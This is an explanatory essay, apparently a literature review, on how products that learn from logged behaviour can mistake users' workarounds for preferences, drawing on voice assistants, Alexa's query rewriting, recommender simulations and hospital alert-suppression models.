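Suppose *V* is 3, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0. The user watches 2 items and gains 4 units. If the platform finds slightly better videos, so that *V* rises to 3.1 and *q* to 0.6, the user watches 2.5 items and gains 5.25 units. If it instead finds videos that are only harder to stop watching, so that *p* rises to one third, the user also watches 2.5 items but gains only 3.5 units. The platform sees the same increase in viewing in both cases. If it keeps raising *p* because this seems to be working, visits grow to 6 items when *p* reaches 0.8. At that point the user gains nothing from them, and any further increase in *p* makes the user quit.

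Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the most beneficial for only two reasons: it has a stronger hold on the user's impulsive side, or it keeps the thoughtful side interested for longer while giving it less benefit per item. The second can happen even to people with perfect self-control, for example when they watch a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

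A person who needs four attempts to set a timer makes four requests to the assistant, so a company that measured success by the number of requests would count this person among its more enthusiastic users.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even the test with the better recogniser assumes that people mostly act to get what they want with less trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any wants, because one can always suppose a planner that produces this behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

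Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Among the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are that they want nothing and just happen to act this way, that they want exactly what they do, and that they want the opposite and always choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proof, that the true explanation is probably more complicated than any of these, because it has to include the person's actual biases.

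A learner that concludes a person likes typing because they type has adopted the second of these explanations. Watching the person for longer would not disprove it, since the result already assumes complete knowledge of how the person behaves in every situation. A change in the effort required would not disprove it either without further assumptions, because someone could insist that the group liked typing under the old recogniser and came to like speaking under the new one.

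Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs that observation alone can't supply about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible behaviour. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree when they judge each other's motives. The voice assistant needs only the modest assumption that hardly anyone wants to be misheard. It is harder to say how much a particular person minds it, so a developer would still want to vary the inconvenience and measure the response.

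Inferring a preference from a choice also requires knowing what the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

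Freedman and colleagues then simulated the problem on small grids, where a robot watched a person's route and tried to infer what the person cared about, such as avoiding lava. They varied which routes the person could take and which ones the robot believed were possible. They measured the loss as how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct list of routes. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tested.

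The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the best route was on the robot's list but closed to the person, and the list also left out routes the person could take. It was 0.23 when the best route was closed but the list included every route the person had. In the worst case, the person took the worst route on the robot's list. If every available route crosses some lava but the robot's list includes a dry one, the robot infers that the person prefers lava.

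The person with the voice assistant is in a similar position. Their real options are typing and speech that fails, but the learner assumes they can choose between typing and speech that works. They prefer working speech to typing and typing to failing speech, so they type. The learner then wrongly infers that they prefer typing to working speech. The simulations suggest that listing failing speech as a separate option would make the error milder, though Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their lists at random and caution that this is not realistic.

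### Is behaviour better evidence than what people say?

Many economists and engineers would reasonably object that behaviour, despite its faults, is still more reliable than asking people what they want. Morewedge and colleagues criticise the reliance on behaviour, but they also reject replacing it entirely with what people say, because people often can't explain their own preferences. They cite research in which users of a film service filled their watch lists with highbrow films but streamed lowbrow ones.

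Answers also depend on how and when someone asks. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) note in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* that people may answer differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses, and that it is unclear which moment reflects what a person "really" wants. They make their case through an invented meeting at a technology company, where one executive proposes tracking what people do and occasionally asking whether they are doing what they most want "given their options".

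Asking people what they most want to do, given their options, would be useless for finding workarounds. A person whose voice assistant keeps failing would truthfully answer that they most want to type. The survey would then match the log, and the company would have two sources of evidence for the mistaken conclusion that this person prefers typing. It would be more useful to ask what people would want if the product worked, as Lea and colleagues did when they had people who stutter imagine accurate speech recognition.

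People's answers are sometimes a better guide to their preferences than their behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report an audit which found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower for users in India. When the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see such posts, the friend's race or religion made no apparent difference. The feed had learned from quick, almost automatic choices. Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on slower decisions, did not have the same bias.

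The objection is right that behaviour is valuable evidence, but it is evidence about *v* − *c*. Asking people about a product that works is a way to estimate *v*, though it has errors of its own. A developer can use both without surveying everyone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest using a small survey to learn how behaviour relates to preference for different kinds of users, then applying that relation to the much larger log. To account for coping, the survey would have to include enough people for whom the product works badly, since the relation differs most for them.

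### Isn't the workaround what the user wants?

Another objection is that all this is true but doesn't matter. The person who types does want to type, given the assistant they have. Opening the keyboard for them saves a tap, while telling them that they would really prefer to speak wouldn't help them.

This is correct for today's product. In the worked example, the second group types 73% of the time, so opening the keyboard first will usually suit them. A model needs only *v* − *c* for this, and the log supplies it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly concede that predicting engagement is no mistake if engagement is a platform's only goal.

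But companies also use logs to decide what to change, and for that they need to know *v* and *c* separately. Suppose a team is deciding whether to improve the recogniser for the second group. Removing *c* would actually raise this group's use of voice from 27% to 73%. It would also be worth an average of 1 unit to them each time they choose, by the standard measure of benefit in a logit model. A team that trusted the learner would expect no change and no benefit, because the learner's estimate has no *c* to remove.

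The team might instead make typing 0.3 units better, since these users seem to like it. That would give them about 0.23 units per choice, less than a quarter of what the better recogniser would. The recogniser might still be too expensive to justify for a tenth of the users, but the team can't judge that fairly if it believes the benefit is zero.

The two uses can also be hard to separate. Opening the keyboard first also changes the product before the next round of training, because reaching speech then takes an extra tap.

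## How does the loop sustain itself, and what stops it?

An assistant that opens the keyboard first for people who type can start a *feedback loop*, in which a model shapes behaviour, the behaviour becomes training data, and the data shape the next model. Users can sustain the loop by leaving the product or by staying and adapting to it. Departures reduce the number of users, but adaptation is harder to notice because it makes the product's error rate look better.

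### When people leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out how departures can feed on themselves. One of their examples is speech recognition. Their model runs in rounds. In each round, every group of users suffers some average *loss*, a number for how badly the product serves them. Some of the group leave, newcomers arrive, and the company retrains on whoever is there. For each group:

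users next round = users now × *ν*(loss) + *b*

Here *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b* is the fixed number of newcomers each round.

Companies usually train a model to minimise the average loss over all users. A bigger group counts for more in that average, so the model fits it better. Fewer of its members then leave, its weight in the average grows, and the next model fits it better still. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even when the groups start out equal in size and equally well served.

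In the simplest example, the model outputs a single number for everyone. One group needs −1, the other needs 1, and each group's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number it needs. If the groups are the same size, the best output is 0, which gives both a loss of 1. Suppose the share of users who stay each round is exp(−loss), or 37% when the loss is 1. With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, both groups settle at about 1,582 users.

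Suppose that by chance one group is 1% above this level and the other 1% below it. Retraining moves the model's number 0.01 towards the bigger group. That group's loss falls to 0.98, the other's rises to 1.02, and after the next departures the imbalance is 1.1%. It keeps growing by about a tenth each round. In the end, the model's number is almost exactly what the bigger group needs, and hardly anyone in that group leaves. The other group keeps only about 2% of its members from one round to the next, so nearly everyone in it is a newcomer.

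Hashimoto and colleagues also give a test for when a fair balance is unstable in this way. It compares two quantities. One measures how strongly a change in the mix of users changes each group's loss, and in this example it is 4. The other is a threshold:

threshold = number of groups × share who leave ÷ how fast the share who stay falls as loss rises

Here this is 2 × 0.632 ÷ 0.368, or about 3.4. Since 4 is more than 3.4, any small disturbance grows.

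The formula includes the share who leave because newcomers replace them, and equal numbers of newcomers join each group however badly the model served that group last time. If people in the example reacted twice as strongly to loss, so that the share who stayed was exp(−2 × loss), newcomers would make up 86% of the users in each round, the threshold would rise to 6.4, and the fair balance would hold. A product that disappoints people can therefore be more stable if they leave quickly, as long as new people from both groups keep arriving.

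If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best number jumps to whatever the bigger group needs as soon as that group has one extra member, so no pattern of staying and leaving can make the balance stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a slightly more realistic task, in which a simple classifier at first served two equal groups well. On most runs, one group shrank by chance, and the classifier's accuracy for that group then fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

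In this model, people who leave disappear. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), they go to a rival. Each user sticks with a favourite product with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks whichever product predicts best for them. Each product learns only from the people who choose it. The paper proves that when habit decides at least half of these choices, there are markets in which a product becomes arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a single model could have served everyone well. It calls this the *overspecialization trap*. In the market constructed for the proof, the trapped product makes no errors on the people who use it, so its makers would see no problem in their own records.

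### Training for the people with the worst results

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy called *distributionally robust optimisation*. A company minimises the worst average loss it could get from any mix of users similar to the actual one, rather than the average loss over the users it has. Training ignores examples with losses below a certain level and gives extra weight to those above it. The company has to decide how small a group it wants to protect, but it doesn't have to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation with the classifier, this kept accuracy at about 80%.

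They also tried the method with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African American English from 10% to 90%, with the rest in standard American English. For each mix, they trained one system in the usual way and one robustly. Then 1,000 crowdworkers each copied ten assigned tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

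The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. The robust method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority's figures fell slightly. This is fairly good evidence that robust training can make autocomplete better for a minority dialect. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because nobody actually left or came back, and people who say they would keep using a product may not do so. Running the whole experiment online would have been too expensive.

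The workers also had to copy the tweets exactly, so they could not adapt their wording to the system's suggestions. Someone writing their own message could accept the standard word the system suggests in place of the one they had in mind, and the system would then record a correct prediction.

Robust training can have side effects too. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the sizes of two groups respond strongly to the model. Each retraining favours whichever group is worse off. That group then grows, the other becomes worse off, and the next retraining favours the other, so the model swings between 0.2 and −0.2 for ever. The paper proposes gentler corrections that settle down under certain conditions. It also proves that, in a simple case with two groups, making one of these corrections stronger never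 widens the gap in loss.

### When people stay and adapt

In the earlier example of voice and typing, the second group valued voice 1 unit more than typing, but the assistant's failures added 2 units of effort, so they spoke only 27% of the time. Suppose the company notices this and moves the voice button into a menu for these users. Reaching it takes another unit of effort, so *v* − *c* falls from −1 to −2 and the group's use of voice drops to 12%.

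A team that believed these people disliked speaking would take this as confirmation. If the team's model always predicted typing for them, its accuracy would rise from 73% before the change to 88% after it. A learner that ignores effort would now estimate that they prefer typing by 2 units, up from 1, even though they value voice just as much as before.

The menu would also hide the benefit of any later repair. If the company made the recogniser work perfectly for this group but left voice in the menu, these users would speak 50% of the time instead of 73%.

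Robust training would not help here, because it focuses on people whose behaviour the model predicts badly, and people who nearly always type are easy to predict.

In speech recognition, adaptation changes the error rate itself. Suppose a recogniser gets 30% of words wrong when members of a group speak naturally, and 8% when they adapt their speech to it. The table shows what happens as they adapt a larger share of their speech, assuming all utterances are equally long. The last column shows a simple method related to robust training, one that weights each kind of speech by its share of the data times its error rate.

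| Share of utterances adapted | Error rate in the log | Natural speech as a share of the data | Weight of natural speech in error-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 19.0% | 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 20% | 48% |
| 95% | 9.1% | 5% | 16% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |

When the group goes from adapting 80% of its utterances to adapting 95%, the logged error falls by more than a quarter, even though the recogniser hasn't improved and its users are working harder. A company that compared groups by error rate would see the gap closing.

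Error-weighted training still helps a good deal when 80% of the recordings are adapted speech. Natural speech is then a fifth of the data but gets nearly half the weight. When 95% are adapted, it gets about a sixth. Once everybody adapts all the time, the log contains no natural speech, so any method that only reweights the log will fail. Error-weighted training also requires a record of which words the recogniser got wrong, and people who give up and type seldom supply a correct transcript.

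Adaptation also reduces a group's influence on the next model. As a drastic simplification, imagine accents as points on a line, with the majority at 0 and a minority at 1. The recogniser works best for the average of the speech in its training data, and the minority supplies a tenth of that data. If the minority spoke naturally, the recogniser would end up at 0.1. If they instead always covered 80% of the distance between their own accent and whatever the recogniser handles best, then after repeated retraining their recordings would be at about 0.22 and the recogniser at about 0.022. They would have about a fifth of the influence that speaking naturally would give them.

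If the company trained a separate recogniser only on this group, the same habit would help them. Their recordings would always be slightly closer to their natural accent than the recogniser was, so each retraining would cover a fifth of the remaining distance. But this works only if people relax their speech as the recogniser improves. If they always put on a full American accent, retraining would not bring the recogniser any closer to their natural one.

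People who adapt easily can also make things harder for those who can't. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a model uses a score to accept or reject people from two equally qualified groups. Members of one group can raise their scores a lot, and members of the other hardly at all. As scores go up, retraining raises the cut-off. It settles at a level where the model is right about everyone in the first group but only 88% of the second, because it rejects qualified people who could not raise their scores. Their example is about people trying to influence a decision, as loan applicants might. A speech recogniser that learned mostly from speakers who can put on an accent could similarly get worse for an older relative who can't.

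### Why retraining can settle on a mistake

A loop of this kind need not get worse for ever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when predictions change the thing they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default charges them a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. The usual response to changing data is to retrain:

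next model = the model with the lowest loss on the data that the current model brings about

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge.

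Products often break the condition about small changes because they turn predictions into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the company automates its decision about the voice button, putting it in the menu for any group that speaks less than 20% of the time. The second group, with voice in the menu, speaks 12% of the time, so the button stays there. If the button had started in plain view, they would have spoken 27% of the time, and it would have stayed in plain view. Both arrangements are stable for the same people and the same recogniser, so which one they get depends only on where the button started.

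A temporary fault can therefore do lasting damage. Suppose the button is in plain view and a bad update makes speaking 1 unit harder for a month. The group's use drops to 12%, and the rule moves the button into the menu. After the company fixes the update, having the button in the menu still makes speaking 1 unit harder, so use stays at 12%.

Recent work suggests that some form of stability is easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies learning methods with *no regret*, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. It proves that if a company picks at random among the successive models such a method produces, the mixture is stable. This holds however people respond to the predictions, and common training methods such as gradient descent have no regret under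 standard conditions.

Farina and Perdomo find this reassuring because it helps explain why ordinary training methods prevent runaway loops. It is less reassuring for people who rely on workarounds. A stable model's predictions look as good as possible on data it helped create, so the company has no reason to change it. For example, the model that always predicts typing for the second group is stable and right 88% of the time.

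Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. This would be a dangerous goal for the voice assistant, because the company could make its predictions perfect by removing voice, so that everyone would type. Both definitions depend only on how well a model predicts people, not on how much effort people put in.

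*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys mathematical models of such loops, which specify how a system's output changes its users' preferences or other internal states. Its case study of recommender systems found that researchers had mostly used these models to anticipate or control effects on society, and had paid much less attention to monitoring real products. The theory is therefore a better guide to what could happen than to how often it does.

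### Can users steer the product themselves?

If a company learns from what people do, people could in principle change what it learns by behaving differently. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much of a burden this would be for them. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. Here, the thoughtful side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise the time users spend.

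One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music at work but is also a fan of a certain singer, whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. Suppose calm music is worth 1 unit to this listener and the singer's songs 0.8, but the songs keep them listening twice as long. The service will play the singer. To change that, the listener has to refuse the songs and lose 0.8 units each time. If most of the signals from other users favour the singer, Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

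horizon needed = value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Here the horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5 plays. A listener who thinks fewer than 5 plays ahead will accept whatever the service plays. If the two kinds of music were worth 1 and 0.95, the horizon would be 20 plays, so a listener has to think further ahead when there is less to gain.

This is easier when listeners have a low-effort way to object. Suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it lowers the listener's utility by 0.1 units. The horizon they need falls from 5 plays to 3.5, because they can show their preferences without refusing every song.

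Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so these numbers illustrate the argument and aren't estimates for a real service. The person with the voice assistant is probably in a worse position. To show that they want to speak, they would have to keep speaking to an assistant that mishears them, at 2 units of extra effort each time. Any improvement would come months later and would depend on other people doing the same. A button that meant "I would rather have said this" would take far less effort, but the company would have to suspect it was needed before adding it.

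### What interrupts the loop

Newcomers help as long as they haven't learned to adapt. Suppose the experienced users in the speech example adapt 95% of their utterances, but newcomers adapt only 20%. If newcomers make up a tenth of the group and speak as often as the others, the share of natural speech in the data rises from 5% to 12.5%. The log would also show a warning sign, an error rate of 25.6% for newcomers compared with 9.1% for experienced users, but an engineer might misinterpret this as the assistant getting used to people's voices. The effect disappears if newcomers have already learned to adapt on another company's assistant, or if the product's reputation keeps them away. The model of Hashimoto and colleagues leaves out the second possibility by keeping the number of newcomers constant.

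Rival products can also help, although they contribute to the overspecialization trap. Narang and colleagues propose that a trapped company *probe* its rivals by collecting their models' predictions about people it never sees and training on them. They tested this on census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, with competing models predicting who had a job. Probing raised a trapped model's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to about 78%, roughly one percentage point below a model trained on everyone. In another run, 50 probed examples produced most of the gain. The data were real, but the researchers simulated the market by grouping similar people and assigning each group a favourite product.

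Probing works only if a company can learn something better from a rival. If every voice assistant on the market has learned from adapted speech, copying a competitor would bring in the same adaptations. A rival whose recogniser works for the group would be more informative, because people who switch to it and start speaking show that they had wanted to speak all along. But the rival would have that evidence, and the company they left would see only that they had gone.

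Data from outside the product avoid this difficulty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that generates several items, lets people choose among them and trains its successor on the choices, while people's tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. If training uses only the chosen items, any item with a large enough initial lead eventually dominates both the output and people's tastes. If each round also includes a large enough share of outside data, the system reaches the same final state regardless of where it started.

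Where the loop settles depends on which outside data the company adds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result. For a speech recogniser, the outside data would have to be ordinary speech.

Reducing the effort works even without better data. Suppose the company that hides the voice button when use falls below 20% introduces a new recogniser that makes speaking 1 unit easier for the second group. With the button still in the menu, their use rises from 12% to 27%. The rule moves the button back into plain view, and their use rises to 50%. If the company later withdrew the new recogniser, use would fall only to 27%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the button would stay in view. In a loop with two stable arrangements, the effects of a temporary improvement can last, just as those of a temporary fault can. This too assumes that people who gave up on voice will try it again.

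A company that can't yet improve the recogniser could still explore by putting the voice button back in plain view for a few hundred randomly chosen members of the group. They would speak 27% of the time, compared with 12% for the others, which would show that the menu itself had suppressed the use of voice. To measure the 2 units of effort that come from the recogniser's failures, the company would still need the earlier test, in which randomly chosen people get a better recogniser.

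## Has the whole loop been observed in a real product?

Direct evidence of the whole loop would show that a product's logs contained a group's coping behaviour, that a model learned from those logs, and that the group got a worse product or missed out on an improvement as a result. Amazon, a hospital system in New York and several teams of recommender researchers have each documented some of this, but none has shown all three for the same group.

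The last part is the hardest to show because it requires a comparison. The maker of a voice assistant could train one model on its ordinary logs and another on logs that mark when people typed after a spoken request failed. It could then randomly assign speakers of a dialect to the two models and see which group got the better assistant. It would also have to ask these people what they wanted. The autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues had real users and trained models, but it only simulated people leaving.

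### How Alexa learns from failed requests

Amazon's Alexa provides the best evidence that a model can correctly infer users' intentions from their workarounds. When Alexa misunderstands a request, many customers rephrase it, and the version that works often reveals what they meant the first time. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from these corrections without anyone labelling the data.

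The system first divides each customer's requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. It converts every request into a standard form, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of the same request count together. A session ends in failure if the customer tells Alexa to stop, or gives up after Alexa fails to carry out the request. Any other ending counts as a success. From three months of sessions by millions of customers, the system then gives each possible rewording a score, which in simplified form is:

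score = chance that people who make the original request go on to this rewording × chance that the rewording succeeds

If the best score is higher than the original request's chance of success, the system stores the pair. From then on, when Alexa hears "play maj and dragons", it plays Imagine Dragons without asking.

Annotators checked 5,679 of these rewrites and judged 93.4% accurate. Amazon then ran a live test for more than two weeks, in which only some customers got the rewrites. Rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly did harm by 11.8 to 1. These results are strong evidence that records of users' workarounds don't always mislead a model.

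The system also made mistakes by treating what customers settled for as what they wanted. It learned to replace "play swaggy playlist" with "shuffle my songs". Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that when a request keeps failing, customers try many alternatives and often end up asking for something generic. The system also learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with "play carter four by lil wayne", which they attribute to a period when the first request usually failed and customers asked for something similar instead.

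Amazon relied on an automatic filter to keep such rewrites out of the live product. The filter removes any rewrite that fails significantly more often than the original request. But a customer who asks for a playlist, gets shuffled songs and lets them play may look satisfied, so the filter could miss some of these mistakes.

### Whom does this method miss?

The system learns from a customer only when a failed request is soon followed by a successful one. It gets no successful rewording from someone who gives up or sets the timer by hand, and it may get no failed request from someone who puts on an American accent before speaking. In the earlier example of speakers who adapt 95% of their utterances, the system would therefore learn very little from the most experienced users, although they make the most effort.

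*A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) describes a similar way to improve the part of an assistant that interprets requests. An automatic tool finds the conversation turns that left the user dissatisfied. This approach would also miss people who have learned to avoid failures by changing how they speak.

A rewrite also needs support from enough customers, and one that helps most people can harm the rest. Suppose Alexa hears "play theme" from 1,000 customers, of whom 950 said "play team" and 50 wanted a song called "Theme". Without a rewrite, only those 50 get the right song. If Alexa changes every such request to "play team", the success rate rises from 5% to 95%. A test across all customers would strongly favour the rewrite, even though the 50 who used to get the right song would now get the wrong one every time.

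Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues at Amazon acknowledge this limitation in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022). They write that for rare or highly personal requests, what the model learns depends on "the more prevalent cohort". They consider this a minor problem in practice because other, personalised parts of Alexa can take over. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2020) describes one possible design for such a part, which corrects a request by drawing on the same user's past successes, for instance in calling a frequent contact.

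A personal memory of this kind could help the woman in Wenzel and Kaufman's study whose family mispronounce relatives' names so that the assistant will find them. After the mispronounced name had worked a few times, the assistant might connect the proper pronunciation with the same contact. The memory would help less if the family's calls rarely succeeded, because the assistant would have few successes to learn from.

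The 2019 test gives one result for all customers. The 2022 test, of a newer version, gives results for six languages but not for accents or dialects within them. Neither test shows whether customers whom Alexa understands badly gained more or less than others. They may have gained more because they had more failures to fix, or less because they had stopped trying.

### A loop inside Alexa

The 2022 paper also documents a feedback loop in the rewriting system itself. Suppose Alexa keeps mishearing "play team" as "play theme". Customers correct it, and the system learns to rewrite "play theme" as "play team by lorde". Customers are now satisfied, but the older version of the system attributed their satisfaction to "play theme" rather than to the rewrite. After more retraining, it would remove the rewrite as unnecessary. The failures would return, customers would correct Alexa again, and the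 system would relearn the same rewrite.

Always counting the rewrite as part of the customer's request causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the customer's annoyance makes the original request look faulty. The system may then drop the bad rewrite slowly or not at all. Ponnusamy and colleagues solved this by comparing how well each request does with and without its rewrite, and weighting the rewrite accordingly.

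When both versions were retrained on new customer feedback, the older one got worse over time while the newer one improved. In a live test of nearly six weeks, the newer version reduced failures by between 22.73% (in German) and 31.22% (in French) compared with the older one. This is good evidence that a real product's effect on its own logs can make later versions worse. But the older version went wrong because it confused its own corrections with the customers' words, so the study isn't an example of a group of users losing out because the system mistook their workarounds for preferences.

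### Recommendations and search results

Researchers have examined such loops more closely in recommenders, mostly through simulations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates the problem with two people who both like dramas, one of whom also likes horror films and the other science fiction. If a recommender shows them dramas first, both will rate the dramas highly. The recommender will then keep recommending dramas and learn little about their other tastes.

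Krauth and colleagues propose correcting for how likely the recommender was to show each item, which improved its predictions in simulations. The correction works because the recommender has these probabilities. To correct for workarounds in the same way, a company would need to know how much effort each option takes for each user, which its system doesn't usually record.

A recommendation can also influence the rating someone gives an item after trying it, which *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) calls "preference pollution". Asking people for ratings would therefore not fully solve the problem.

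In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) examined the effects on a minority separately. They started with about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, 28% of them women. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender suggested films, simulated users picked some of them, and the recommender learned from their picks. Users were more likely to pick films that were higher on their lists.

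The women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than the men's did, and towards the initial average for all users, which men had dominated. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded tastes changed. A formula chose these films, not real women. The study shows how a recommender could misrepresent a minority, but it contains no coping behaviour and no evidence from a live product.

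Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, used more realistic records of what 1,021 Amazon customers had bought and what 366 Last.fm users had listened to. They simulated two years of use with eight recommenders, retrained monthly, and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. By the end, Last.fm users who had followed more recommendations spread their listening more evenly across artists. But over the course of each simulation, people's choices became less diverse, regardless of how often they followed the recommendations.

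Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but it appears to occur even when people never follow a recommendation. It may be partly due to how independent choices are simulated, with 40% of the options coming from what a person has already consumed and another 40% from what is popular with everyone. The main results are also averages over all users, so they don't show whether the loop affects some groups more than others.

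Search engines can already account for a similar distortion called *position bias*, the tendency to click on results near the top of the page. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes such effects of presentation as well known.

A common way to correct for position bias treats a click as the outcome of two steps:

chance of a click = chance that the person looks at the result × chance that they click on it after looking

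Suppose 90% of people look at the first result and 30% look at the fifth, and 40% of those who look at either one click on it. The first result gets clicks from 36% of people and the fifth from 12%. A model that ignored position would rate the first result three times as good. If the search engine swaps the two for some randomly chosen people, each result's click rate will change with its position, which shows that the page layout caused the difference. Dividing each result's click rate by the share of people who look at it gives 40% for both.

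This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how many people look at each result. People who use screen readers often hear results one after another. If only 10% of them reached the fifth result, and 40% of those clicked on it, the overall click rate would be 4%. Dividing this by the general figure of 30% would give about 13% instead of 40%, so the search engine would still underestimate how useful the result was to them. A company would find this out only if it measured position bias separately for screen reader users.

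Position bias is only indirect evidence for the full loop, because most people who click on the first result aren't coping with a design that excludes them.

### Alerts that doctors ignore

Hospitals have unusually good records of how users cope with bad design. Their software shows doctors alerts about things like drug interactions and overdue vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites research which found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides are justified, but ignoring an important alert can harm or even kill a patient.

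The reason for an override is seldom obvious from the record. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate, come at a bad moment or concerned an exception the doctor already knew about. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* describes doctors who order the wrong drug on purpose because the resulting alert will suggest the right one. A model could mistake such an order for a real error that the alert caught.

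The closest hospital case to the full loop is a system New York University's hospitals used to hide reminders about the shingles vaccine. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, trained a model to predict whether a doctor would respond to a reminder. The doctor's past responses affected the prediction most, but the model also used information about the patient. Each day, the hospitals retrained the model on the latest records and hid the reminders it rated least likely to get a response.

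They switched the system on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It hid 43.7% of the reminders that doctors would have seen for scheduled appointments. Doctors ordered an average of 326.3 vaccinations a week with the system on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the hidden reminders had mostly been useless. But the test had only three weeks in each condition, and orders varied considerably from week to week, so it could have missed a drop of 10%.

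The system could also reinforce its own mistakes. If a doctor ignores reminders because they appear at a bad moment, the model will learn to hide them from that doctor. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure how the doctor would have responded to a hidden reminder, so the mistake would be hard to discover. The harm would fall on the doctor's patients, who might miss a vaccination.

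Chen and colleagues found that the kinds of doctors who responded to reminders did not change during the trial. They inferred that the kinds of patients who were offered the vaccine had not changed either, and planned to check this in later work. Their study includes a live model that learns from ignored alerts, but it doesn't show that bad design caused the doctors to ignore them, or that any group of patients lost out.

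Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a similar model on 6,453 prescriptions from a hospital in Taiwan. Given one alert that a doctor had accepted and one that a doctor had rejected, the model could tell which was which about 94% of the time. They suggest hiding the alerts that a doctor would probably reject, or showing them less intrusively, and emailing each doctor a weekly summary of all alerts. Doctors could then notice what the model had hidden, though perhaps too late for some patients. The hospital had not put the model into use.

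### Patients who miss appointments

Two other medical cases have clearer evidence of harm to a group, although neither is about an interface. In the first, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used program that chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients, and the program underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study shows that a live product can treat a barrier to care as a lack of need, with large effects. It doesn't show that the program's decisions distorted its later training data.

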